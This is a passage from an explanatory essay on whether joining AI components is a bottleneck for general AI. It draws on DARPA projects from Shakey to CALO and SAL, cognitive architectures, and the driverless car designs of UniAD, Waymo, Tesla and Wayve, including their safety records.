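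But some of the largest collections grew so fast because they left out part of what a learned connection needs. O'Shei points out that video of human hands contains none of the joint forces, touch readings or motor limits of any particular robot. Developers are also still buying more data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a startup that gets gig workers to film physical tasks from their own viewpoint and whose customers include three leading AI labs. Generalist AI nearly doubled its data after declaring the shortage over, and acknowledged that GEN-0 had not been good enough for commercial use.

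Simulation might fill some of the gap. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder calls his field "science rich and data poor". He is confident that the winning method will build simulations from real scenes, have robots practise in them by reinforcement learning, and then return them to the real world. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton objected that any simulation is microscopic compared with the world, and Javed added that engineers have to keep correcting it. They would rather have an AI agent learn its own simulator from experience.

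Goldberg prefers to put robots to work now, using modules that engineers can test and replace one at a time, and to record what the robots do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. This complicates the view that connections must be learned, because systems with hand-engineered parts are producing the data that could train their replacements. But sorting packages is a narrow task, and Goldberg expects robots to move only gradually into related skills.

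Data is much less scarce when every part is software. If a language model uses a search tool and a database, each run can leave a complete record of what all three did, at little cost. This is why Moonshot could train its orchestrator through repeated practice. The data argument is therefore strongest for robots and weakest for assistants that work entirely on a computer.

### Two versions of the view, with opposite timing

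The objector expected learned connections to be a bottleneck but also thought a unified system might succeed first, and these expectations lead to opposite forecasts.

In the delay version, developers keep building separate parts, and each pair that must work closely together needs its own data and training. A team that replaces the camera software may have to retrain the links to it. General AI could then be years away even if every part is excellent.

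In the unified version, developers give up on joining parts and train one network on everything. General AI could then arrive early, while attempts to join separate parts still look hopeless.

Recent models offer some support for the unified version. When Moonshot developed *Kimi K2.5*, it compared mixing images into the training from the start with adding them only in the last fifth, with the same total amounts of text and images. The early mix scored 43.8 on visual reasoning and the late one 39.0. Vedder reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose early training included first-person video and teleoperation recordings, can control robots on basic tasks without further training for them. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a single mind covering everything from small movements to abstract plans is "within reach". He has a stake in this claim because he and Javed have founded a company to build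 such a mind. Their design also depends on continual learning, which today's language models lack.

Which version is right depends largely on which obstacle is most serious. A unified system can pass gradients through the whole network, and it doesn't have to compress what it senses into a sentence partway through. If blocked gradients and lost information are the main obstacles, such a system may come soon. But it still needs records of seeing, planning and moving together, and it may need more of them than a small link between two frozen models would. If the main obstacle is a lack of data, the unified system would be delayed too.

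Goldberg accepts Sutton's lesson and believes that end-to-end models will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but for the next few years he is counting on engineered modules to get robots working and collecting data. There is less reason to expect this intermediate stage to last long for AI that works only through a computer, where complete records are easy to collect.

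## What earlier projects to combine AI components found

Herd and his critics agreed that joining AI components had been hard in the past, but disagreed about whether that experience still applies to systems with a general model. Projects to combine components date back to the 1960s, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, sponsored the largest ones.

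A project can disappoint because its parts are unreliable, even if they are joined well. Suppose a system has five parts that each work 80% of the time, independently, with perfect links between them. A task that needs all five will succeed only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, and an observer could easily blame the links. If the system improves when engineers change only the links, or only one part, then whatever they changed was holding it back. None of the DARPA projects was a controlled experiment, but in several of them the engineers made one of these changes.

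### Shakey's small world

Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI) built a wheeled robot named Shakey. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, call it the first robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings. All three had managed AI research at DARPA, so they know its projects well but are not neutral about them.

Shakey's software had three layers. The bottom layer ran the motors and read the sensors. The middle layer combined simple movements into actions such as GOTO and PUSH, and also contained the vision software. The top layer was a planner called STRIPS, which chose a sequence of actions from a short list. Each action on the list was a hand-written interface to a combination of movements that the researchers had prepared.

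STRIPS, Shakey's planner, worked backwards from the goal. If someone told Shakey to push a box off a raised platform, STRIPS determined that the robot first had to be on the platform. To get there, it had to roll up a ramp, and before that it had to push away anything blocking the ramp. Reversing these steps gave the plan, which was to clear the ramp, climb it and push the box. A typical plan had six steps, and Shakey could store a plan and later reuse it as a single action.

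The planner also affected what the robot looked for. Shakey interpreted only the parts of its camera images that the current task required. Around 1970 the team added a program that translated simple English commands into the logical statements STRIPS used.

The links therefore worked, but in a world of rooms, corridors, doors, light switches, ramps and boxes. That world was small enough for the researchers to list every relevant action and kind of fact in advance. A kitchen has far too many to list. DARPA's funding ended in 1972, when the agency was still interested in the reasoning problems but not in the robot hardware.

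### Five expert systems that disagreed

In the 1980s DARPA and the US Air Force tried to build an electronic adviser for fighter pilots, called Pilot's Associate. It consisted of expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from rules engineers have collected from specialists. Banks and Lizza (1991) list five subsystems in *Pilot's Associate*. One assessed the situation outside the aircraft, and another assessed the aircraft's condition. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, a mission planner adjusted the wider plan, and an interface connected the other four subsystems to the pilot.

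A team at the aerospace company Lockheed used detailed engineering methods to get the five systems to communicate properly, and succeeded. But when the team first ran the systems together, each followed its own strategy, and the pilot got conflicting advice.

This can happen when every message is correct. In an invented example, an enemy aircraft appears while the pilot is flying to a target, and each planner scores three options out of ten according to its own aim.

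| Option | Tactics planner's score | Mission planner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn and attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Take a detour around the threat | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Hold course | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The tactics planner recommends attacking and the mission planner recommends holding course. If both aims matter equally, the best choice is the detour, which neither planner recommends. To find it, the planners would have to share their goals and how well each option serves them, because exchanging recommendations more reliably would not be enough.

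Lockheed's team dealt with the conflict by adding a "plan and goal graph", which links goals to the plans that could achieve them, and plans to actions. If the pilot suddenly turns away from a missile, the software can trace the turn to a plan to evade, and from there to the goal of surviving. The other subsystems can then support that goal instead of suggesting an attack. According to Brachman and colleagues, the graph gave all the components a common set of goals and kept them in line with what the pilot was trying to do.

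This is the clearest integration failure in the record. The five systems worked and could exchange messages, and the engineers solved the problem by changing what the systems shared. They wrote the solution by hand and did not need a general model or a trained connection, but they were dealing with only one kind of job, whose goals they could write down. Brachman and colleagues give no figures for how much conflicting advice remained.

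Pilot's Associate still never reached combat pilots, partly because its components were weak. It had no general way to reason about geometry, for example to recognize an enemy's manoeuvre and work out where it would lead. The hardware was also inadequate. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that the system would need a fighter to carry the kind of computing power that then filled whole rooms. Better links between components would not have solved either problem. The Army thought the approach worth continuing, though, and *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes a five-year, $80 million programme to develop it for helicopters.

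### What the Army kept from Command Post of the Future

After Pilot's Associate, DARPA moved away from large combined systems and mostly funded individual technologies. In the late 1990s it tried again to build a combined system with Command Post of the Future, which was meant for military commanders and their staff. The original design had modules for combining information, managing a knowledge base, planning and reasoning, understanding speech and gestures, and displaying the results.

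The developers built a series of prototypes and let officers try each one. The final system left out most of the ambitious parts, including speech, gesture and the heavier knowledge-based components. It kept a shared display that drew on dozens of separate sources of information, and users could drag an item from a colleague's screen onto their own. The Army adopted the system for command and control.

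The link that survived was a loosely structured data format with no schema, or fixed list of fields that every record has to fill in. New sources therefore did not have to match categories chosen years earlier. The software did not have to define exactly what the information meant, because an officer would be looking at it. If two reports gave different positions for the same unit, the officer could notice and make a phone call.

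The reasons the heavier parts failed are less clear. Brachman and colleagues report that speech and gesture were not ready for real use until a later programme, which suggests that those components were weak. They do not explain whether the knowledge-based modules reasoned badly, took too much work to maintain or did not fit with the rest of the system.

### CALO and the problem of many learners

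DARPA's next attempt was a much larger programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns, which began in 2003. Its best-known project was CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, led by SRI. CALO was supposed to do the work of an office assistant: sort email, prepare for meetings, transcribe them, track what people had promised to do, and learn routine tasks by watching or being told.

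Sources differ on CALO's size. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* gives five years, $150 million and more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, but these figures seem to cover the whole programme. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, wrote in a note published with Brachman and colleagues' history that more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities worked on CALO itself.

In MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007), William Mark, a vice president at SRI, gave an example of how combining components could help. Speech recognition was poor at transcribing meetings, but a system with access to the participants' email and documents could use them to work out who was in the room and what project names and slang to expect. This benefit is plausible, but he gave no measurements.

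DARPA also designed a test that was hard to pass by improving the parts separately. Every year the teams had to show how much a week of learning had improved the whole system's performance. Adding more knowledge by hand beforehand would have tended to raise the score at the start of the week as well as at the end. Continued funding depended on the result. Brachman and colleagues admit that preparing for the tests was often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive, but they say the pressure produced new ideas.

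Many of CALO's parts were learning at once from incomplete and unreliable evidence, and they could reach incompatible conclusions, a problem Shakey had mostly avoided. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington and others worked on a "probability consistency engine" to reconcile those conclusions by combining logic with probability.

In a much simplified example, the email software assigns a 70% probability that a message belongs to the budget project, while the calendar software assigns a 60% probability that it belongs to the hiring project. These are the only two projects, and a logical rule requires each message to belong to exactly one. If each program acts on its own estimate, CALO files the message under the budget project and schedules the follow-up meeting with the hiring team.

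If the two projects were equally likely to begin with and the programs used independent evidence, the combined probability is

P(budget) = (0.70 × 0.40) / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 61%

Both programs can now treat it as a budget message and record that this is uncertain. But if both had relied on the same subject line, the calculation would count that clue twice. To avoid that, someone has to know what evidence each program used. Because the programs keep learning, an adjustment that works now may be wrong a month later.

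Some members of the project used the full CALO every day, but the versions intended for wider use were much lighter. CALO Express worked with Microsoft Outlook and PowerPoint. Another offshoot, Active Ontologies, was a toolkit that let developers connect AI components by dragging and dropping them. It became the technical foundation of Siri, a company that SRI spun out in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010 and released Siri as a voice assistant on the iPhone 4S in 2011.

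Siri, sometimes cited as proof that CALO succeeded, showed that a tool for connecting components could be valuable, but it had far fewer abilities than the research system. CALO's hardest aim was to build an assistant whose many parts all learned from one user and stayed consistent. That assistant did not become a mass-market product at that time.

### Eighty-four designs for a mind

Researchers who designed cognitive architectures such as ACT-R worked on integration more directly. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) examined 84 of these architectures, including 49 that were still active, and more than 900 projects that used them. They found that no architecture came close to supporting even the review's limited set of abilities, which included perception, attention, memory, learning and reasoning.

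Many of the parts were weak or missing. Almost half of the architectures had no vision, and most of the others used simulations or carefully controlled settings. Robots searched for objects with bright colours or recognizable shapes, and researchers sometimes stuck barcodes on objects to help identify them. The DIARC architecture was meant to handle requests like "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?", but that work was still at an early stage.

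There was also evidence that earlier projects integrated their components poorly. Researchers had largely neglected how high-level thought and perception should influence each other. When developers combined several senses in an architecture, they usually tailored the combination to one application.

Most of the architectures also could not carry what they had learned from one task to the next. For each new task, researchers built a separate model or supplied a new knowledge base or set of parameters. Kotseruba and Tsotsos name one exception, SPA, which could perform eight unrelated tasks without being reset. So an architecture could appear to have many abilities even though no single working system had them all.

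Progress was also slow. The average project in the review was about 15 years old, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that assembling even the basic components takes years, after which major changes become harder. This fits the view that integration is a bottleneck, but only a few of the projects explicitly aimed at general AI. More than a third of the applications reproduced psychology experiments, where a model may succeed by matching human reaction times even if it can do nothing else.

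### BICA ended before anyone built it

In 2005 DARPA began the Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) programme, which funded teams of neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists to design software based on how the parts of the brain work together. Integration was a central aim. According to Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007), a team at the University of Maryland planned to keep its simulated world simple so that it could concentrate on joining the components. George Mason University's *BICA Project* explains that another team planned to combine rules and neural networks "from the outset".

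Randall O'Reilly, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, led one of the teams. His group already had computer models of several brain areas, including one for vision that could recognize 100 everyday objects. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, he predicted major strides within five to ten years "just by gluing these existing models together" and giving them harder tasks, but he warned that any timetable was highly uncertain.

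DARPA spent about $9.5 million on the design phase. It planned to spend $50 million to $100 million over five years on a second phase of building and testing, but never started it. *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (Coughlin, 2007) reports that David Gunning, who managed the programme and later co-wrote the DARPA history, confirmed this. His statement is better evidence than a Route Fifty article published five months later, which said the second phase was under way. DARPA's website was still inviting proposals after the cancellation, which may explain the mistake.

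A DARPA spokeswoman gave "changing priorities" as the reason and said the agency regularly reviewed programmes for technical progress and available resources. O'Reilly acknowledged that progress would have been hard to measure. One idea was to train the software on one video game and then grade it on another.

Nobody built BICA's combined systems, so it provides almost no evidence about whether they would have worked, although people sometimes list it among the failures of brain-inspired AI. It does show that a sponsor can lose interest before integration produces measurable results.

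### How SAL joined rules to a neural network

Two groups with very different approaches built a combined system. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University worked on ACT-R, the architecture of modules and if-then rules that Herd later compared AutoGPT to. O'Reilly's group worked on Leabra, which simulates networks of neurons. The groups began collaborating in 2006, and *SAL* (Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues, 2008) describes the result. The name stands for "Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra".

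ACT-R could direct a search lasting several minutes, but its vision module could not recognize an object from raw pixels. Leabra could recognize objects, but nobody had shown that it could find its way around a complicated space. The researchers therefore replaced ACT-R's vision module with a Leabra network.

This was possible because of how ACT-R's modules communicate. Each module has a buffer, a small store of information that the rules can read. A rule can send a request to a module, which later puts its result in its buffer. The rest of ACT-R did not depend on how the new vision module worked, as long as the module accepted the same requests and returned results in the same form.

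The demonstration took place inside Unreal Tournament, a shooting game. After an operator typed "find armor", ACT-R steered a character through the rooms, chose an object and directed the vision module's attention to it. The Leabra network then named the object's category from its image. If the category was "armor", the character walked over and picked the object up. Otherwise, ACT-R moved on to the next object.

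The combined system could do a task that neither half could do alone, and the researchers achieved this by replacing one part. This is some evidence that weak components can be the obstacle and that a simple link can be enough. But the researchers had made the task easier by giving ACT-R the positions of the objects and the points it could walk to as ready-made symbols, so it did not have to work them out from the picture. They also managed the training that matched pictures to names themselves.

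The link carried very little information. If the network can distinguish 100 kinds of object, as O'Reilly's models could, its answer contains at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. That is enough to find armour but not to judge whether it is damaged. Thought could influence sight only by choosing where to look. Jilk and colleagues thought it would be more natural and efficient to tell the vision module what the system was looking for and let it find the best match in view.

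In 2007, Niels Taatgen, Herd, Jilk and two others built a second model with a closer connection between ACT-R and Leabra. They wanted to reproduce the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of images tend to miss a second target that appears shortly after the first. ACT-R's control process used the changing levels of activity inside the Leabra network instead of waiting for a finished label. The model reproduced details that earlier models had missed, such as a smaller blink when people exert less control. This supports the argument that a closer connection can carry useful information that a label leaves out, although reproducing a laboratory effect is very different from building a capable assistant.

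Jilk and colleagues wanted the rules to shape what the network learned, and the network to produce new symbols for the rules to use, but this harder half of the project remained a plan. They expected serious technical problems in joining the two, and found while trying that neither theory explained where symbols come from. Two of the four authors also worked for a company that stood to gain from SAL's funding, so their claims about its promise call for some caution.

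Herd took part in the attentional-blink work, so he had first-hand experience of this kind of integration. It is unclear whether SAL was one of the two projects he later called a nightmare.

O'Reilly's prediction looks too hopeful in light of a later account of Leabra that he co-wrote. *The Leabra Cognitive Architecture* (O'Reilly, Hazy and Herd, 2015) reports that most published Leabra models had explored its components separately, and that models with much of the full architecture were recent. The most complex one came from ICArUS, a programme on how people find patterns in incomplete and unreliable data, funded by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The model could coordinate several kinds of reasoning through a series of tasks that take a person about an hour. At first it needed hand-built supports to keep it on track, which the researchers gradually removed. Joining the models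 did produce a system within ten years, but it took several laboratories, and the system was a simulation of people doing a particular set of tasks.

### Whether the difficulty lies in interfaces or in beliefs

Brachman and colleagues conclude from DARPA's projects that ordinary systems integration, which connects pieces of hardware and software, approaches the problem of combining AI components at the wrong level. They argue that a system is intelligent because its parts use and depend on one another's knowledge, so the difficulty lies more in aligning "knowledge/beliefs" than in the interfaces between components.

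They illustrate this with a person assembling a desk. To notice that a drawer is going in upside down, the person has to combine what they see with what they know about how people use desks. If the drawer doesn't fit, they may have to reread the instructions, compare this desk with an earlier one or ask for help. A system with excellent separate programs for vision, reading and planning could still install the drawer upside down if the vision program has no information about what a drawer is for.

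Brachman and colleagues also argue that learning cannot be confined to one part. If several parts learn, each changes what the system as a whole believes, and the system needs a way to keep those changes compatible. They think the system needs to reconcile beliefs and intentions from different parts before it acts.

Pilot's Associate is the best evidence that conflicting beliefs make components hard to combine, because its components gave conflicting advice even though their messages arrived correctly. CALO also supports this view, since its researchers needed special mechanisms to keep its learning components consistent. But many of the recorded failures had nothing to do with conflicting beliefs, such as when an architecture couldn't see and so had no visual beliefs to reconcile.

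The distinction between beliefs and interfaces is also not entirely clear. The plan and goal graph could be described as a better interface, since Lockheed's engineers wrote it by hand and it had fields for goals that the original interface left out. But a format can only represent a disagreement between two parts. Something else has to determine which part is right, and in CALO it had to keep doing so as the parts changed.

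If the thesis is correct, it supports the general-model view in one respect. A language model can read reports from several subsystems, compare them with background knowledge and write one account of the situation for all the subsystems to use, so nobody has to foresee every possible conflict. But this works only for beliefs that the subsystems can report in a form the model can read.

The thesis is harder to apply to learned connections. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts to improve the same final result, which might have prevented Lockheed's five systems from following separate strategies. But parts can produce a good joint result in training even if they rely on different assumptions about the world, as the vision software and the arm did in the earlier tomato example.

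### Whether a general part would have made the difference

Supporters of the general-model view can reply that none of these systems contained a general model, so their difficulties are a poor guide to systems that have one. This includes ACT-R and similar architectures. Their designers meant them to cover the whole of cognition, but only the arrangement of the parts was general, and researchers usually had to supply the knowledge for each task separately.

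How far the reply succeeds depends on what held each project back.

| Project | What joined the parts | What limited the result | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey | Named actions and logical statements | Researchers had to foresee everything in its world | Narrow knowledge |
| Pilot's Associate | Messages, then a plan and goal graph | Conflicting advice, then poor geometric reasoning and too little computing power | Integration, then weak parts |
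| Command Post of the Future | Loosely structured data that people interpreted | Speech was not ready, and heavier reasoning modules did not survive trials | Weak parts, possibly integration |
| CALO | Shared knowledge and a consistency engine | Many parts learned at once from unreliable evidence | Integration and weak parts |
| BICA | Nothing, as the building phase never began | DARPA withdrew | No test |
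| SAL | Object names passed through buffers | Simplified task and little influence of thought on sight | Integration only partly attempted |

The reply is strongest for the problem of narrow knowledge, because a language model already has much of the everyday knowledge that engineers once had to write in. It is also fairly strong for conflicting advice, because a model given both planners' recommendations in the example above could identify the conflict and assess the drawbacks of each option.

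General capability helps less when the components themselves are weak. A general model directing Pilot's Associate would still have needed a source of geometric reasoning and a computer small enough to fit in the aircraft. But a component that was weak in an earlier project isn't necessarily weak now. DARPA cancelled its Autonomous Land Vehicle in 1988, but after a decade and a half of research on the separate technologies, robot cars completed a desert course in its 2005 Grand Challenge. Speech recognition was unusable in Command Post of the Future, but little more than a decade later it was the front end of Siri.

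Some of the difficulty in earlier projects was also organizational. Brachman and colleagues note that researchers on vision, language and planning had formed separate communities, and that bringing them together usually took an outside sponsor with a lot of money. CALO's engineers had to combine software from more than 20 institutions. A company that builds its own general model and controls the software around it has fewer of these problems, whichever view of integration is right.

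These points make the historical record only weak evidence against the general-model view, not evidence for it. The reply explains why earlier attempts might have failed, but someone has to build systems that contain a general model to show that it succeeds where they did not. In 2006, O'Reilly also had a new ingredient, working models of several brain areas, and good reasons to think that the remaining work was mostly joining them together.

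In these projects, the people who used the systems supplied a kind of general intelligence. The officers using Command Post of the Future could interpret reports in almost any form, notice contradictions and decide what to do about them. With people in that role, a simple link between dozens of sources was good enough for the Army to adopt. Pilot's Associate also had a human user, but a fighter pilot has only seconds to respond. The pilot could presumably notice conflicting advice but had no time to resolve it, so the engineers had to resolve the conflict inside the software.

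The two projects differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier argument about speed. A general model that takes over the officers' role has time to read, compare and ask questions. In the cockpit, it would have to be much faster than the pilot to be useful, or the subsystems would have to agree before their advice reached the model.

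## Driverless cars: separate modules or one trained network

Over more than forty years of work on driverless cars, engineers have tried hand-written links, learned connections and single networks on the same task. If the learned-connection view is right, hand-written links should have held the cars back until trained ones replaced them, and a car run by a single network might have succeeded first. If the general-model view is right, joining the parts should have become much easier once capable vision-language models appeared around 2023.

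### From walking pace to the desert race

DARPA began its Autonomous Land Vehicle programme in August 1984. According to *DARPA's Impact on AI*, the aerospace company Martin Marietta received $10.6 million for the first 42 months to join parts from at least six other organizations. The perception subsystem found the edges of the road in images from a camera and a laser scanner. The reasoning subsystem used those edges to produce a smooth path, which the pilot subsystem turned into steering commands.

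In August 1987 the vehicle made its first cross-country trip guided by its own sensors. Over the next year or so it completed about 75% of its test trips and reached 5 km/h, although the chassis could do 29 km/h on rough ground. The main difficulty was processing images quickly and accurately, which suggests that weak image processing limited the vehicle more than the links between its modules did.

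In 2004, sixteen years after cancelling the programme, DARPA held its first Grand Challenge, which offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 starters got more than about 5% of the way. The second Grand Challenge, in October 2005, covered 132 miles. DARPA reported at the time that five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. *DARPA's Impact on AI* gives the number of finishers as four, five and six in different places. Six is the number of teams that completed the 2007 Urban Challenge, which added traffic.

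Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the 2005 race at an average of about 31 km/h. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe the car's software as about 30 modules running at once. Sensor modules collected readings from lasers, a camera, radar and satellite positioning. Perception modules turned the readings into maps of the ground ahead and an estimate of the car's position. A planner used these to choose a path, and control modules converted the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brake.

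Information flowed in one direction, from the sensors to the wheels, and no central program coordinated the modules. Each module ran at its own pace and timestamped its data, so the lasers could supply data 75 times a second without waiting for the camera, which did so about 12 times a second. Another module restarted any program that crashed. Many of the modules used machine learning internally, but engineers designed the links between them.

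Hand-written links were therefore good enough to get a car across a desert, though the race made the job easier. DARPA gave each team a list of 2,935 points along the route, with the width of the track and the speed limits, so Stanley did not have to choose a route. When a faster car caught up with a slower one, officials paused the slower one, so no car had to deal with another moving car.

### How an error passes along the chain

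City streets are harder. Suppose a pedestrian is standing half hidden behind a parked van. The perception module gives a 30% probability that the shape is a person, but its engineers have set it to report only objects with a probability of at least 50%, so it doesn't report the shape to the planner. A 30% chance of a pedestrian is a good reason to slow down, but even a perfect planner can't respond to a person missing from its input. If the engineers lower the threshold to 10%, the car may start braking for shadows.

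Adding a field for the probability would help, but the planner could also use other details, such as which way the person is facing. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, argued in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," he said.

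Training the modules separately doesn't solve the problem either. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the interfaces between such modules brittle, because the scores perception modules optimize may have little to do with planning. The 50% threshold also blocks the gradient that could correct this mismatch.

A single network replaces the whole chain of modules. In the late 1980s, a neural network called ALVINN turned images of a road into steering commands. PilotNet, a much later network trained on recordings of human drivers, did the same on real roads.

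Errors also accumulated in these networks, but from one moment to the next rather than from one module to the next. People drive well most of the time, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car drifting towards a ditch. A small steering mistake puts the car in a position that was rare in training, where the network is likely to make a bigger mistake. Two cars with the same view of a junction may also need to turn different ways because they have different destinations, so researchers had to add the route as an input.

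### UniAD and the middle design

Engineers can also keep the modules but train the links between them. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, UniAD, which has modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting how other road users will move, forecasting which spaces they will occupy, and planning.

The modules exchange vectors called queries. The tracking module produces a vector for each car or pedestrian, and the motion module combines these with vectors for the lanes and crossings. Because training shapes these vectors, the one for a pedestrian can include information about what the person may do next. The researchers trained the perception modules first and then the whole system together, because they found this more stable than training everything together from the start.

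They also tested several arrangements of the modules on recorded drives:

| Arrangement | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate of planned paths |
|---|---|---|
| All five tasks share image features but have separate outputs | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion forecasts feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All the modules joined | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

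The first and last arrangements cover the same five tasks, so much of the difference in their results probably comes from connecting the tasks. Training one network only to plan was better than leaving the tasks unconnected, but worse than joining them. In some cases, UniAD planned a sensible path even after its tracking module had missed an object. Its planner can use the image features directly, so it has a second source of information about a pedestrian the tracker misses.

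However, part of the improvement in safety may come from a hand-written formula. After UniAD proposes a path, the formula moves it away from spaces the system predicts will be occupied. In another of the researchers' tests, adding this step reduced the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%. The formula needs the occupancy forecast, so it may explain some of the drop between the last two rows.

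UniAD also never had to recover from its own mistakes in testing. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), its developers used only open-loop tests, in which the system proposes a path but the recording of a human driver continues unchanged. The car therefore stays on the human's route, and the system's errors can't build up and take it off course.

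Later research gives some support to both the modular and the single-network designs. In *UniTeD* (2026), training perception and planning jointly scored 2.8 points higher on a planning benchmark than training them separately. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) criticises UniAD's modules on practical grounds, because they take up 71.8% of the system's running time. A simpler network without them produced a plan in 138 milliseconds, compared with 465 for UniAD. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.9 metres in the shorter time and 6.5 metres in the longer one.

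### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve use

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team. Its early software had separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this approach "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. The company gradually moved to fewer, larger models.

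By December 2025, the core of Waymo's system had three parts, according to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. The parts exchange learned vectors, and the gradient passes back through all three during training. The cars run smaller models trained to imitate the large ones.

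Although Waymo trains its system end to end, engineers can still check part of what it is doing. The system produces readable lists of objects and road features alongside its vectors, and a separate validation layer checks every proposed path against traffic laws and the limits of physics.

Tesla has gone further towards a single network. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". It replaced the old code with an end-to-end system around 2023. The British company Wayve has trained a single network for the whole driving task since it started in 2017.

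Understanding AI argues that the three companies are more alike than their marketing suggests. For example, Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" that may do a similar job to Waymo's fast encoder, though Wayve has published little about it. Drago Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, so an end-to-end system can still have modules. He saw no consensus yet on whether such a system should have just one component.

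Commercial interests make the companies' claims harder to judge. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has tried such systems, which gives his claim some weight, but Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour a company with its head start. Tesla and Wayve have benefited from investors' enthusiasm for a simpler approach.

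### What their safety records can and can't show

Waymo has by far the clearer record of driving without anyone at the wheel. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

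Waymo's safety figures cover about 271 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. Both figures count crashes regardless of fault. The first amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. One or two more serious crashes would noticeably change that percentage, but the airbag figure is based on hundreds of expected crashes.

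Most Tesla customers use the standard version of Full Self-Driving, which requires a human driver to supervise it. Tesla reported 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving in the second quarter of 2026. It has claimed that cars using the software have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. That figure measures the software and the supervising human together, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone.

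Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic, disputes Tesla's account in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Motorhead counted 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in federal reports for January to September 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and argued that crashes had grown faster than miles driven. Only 42% of the miles in Tesla's October safety report were off the highway, whereas Waymo's comparison has focused on surface streets. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about individual crashes.

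Tesla's driverless Cybercab service is a closer match for Waymo's, but it is very new. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened during driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a human driver on board. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles the cars drove.

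Better crash data would still not settle which software design is safer. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, and they operate on urban roads that the company has mapped in detail beforehand. Tesla relies on cameras. If a Tesla hits something in fog, its cameras may have failed to detect the object, which would be a problem for a modular system too. A fair test would run both kinds of software in identical cars on the same roads. The nearest public equivalents are experiments like those on UniAD and *UniTeD*, which hold more of these conditions constant but measure planning on benchmarks.

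### How far the connections changed, and why

Learned connections have replaced many of the hand-written fields that older systems used to pass information from perception to planning, which fits the learned-connection view. That view's other prediction, that a unified system may succeed first, has less support from driving so far, because the industry leader still uses three large components and a separate safety check.

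The change was also slow. Almost forty years passed between ALVINN and Waymo's 2025 description of its system, and Waymo had been working on driverless cars for 16 of them. A lack of ordinary driving data is unlikely to be the main reason, because anyone driving a car with cameras can record the road and the matching steering.

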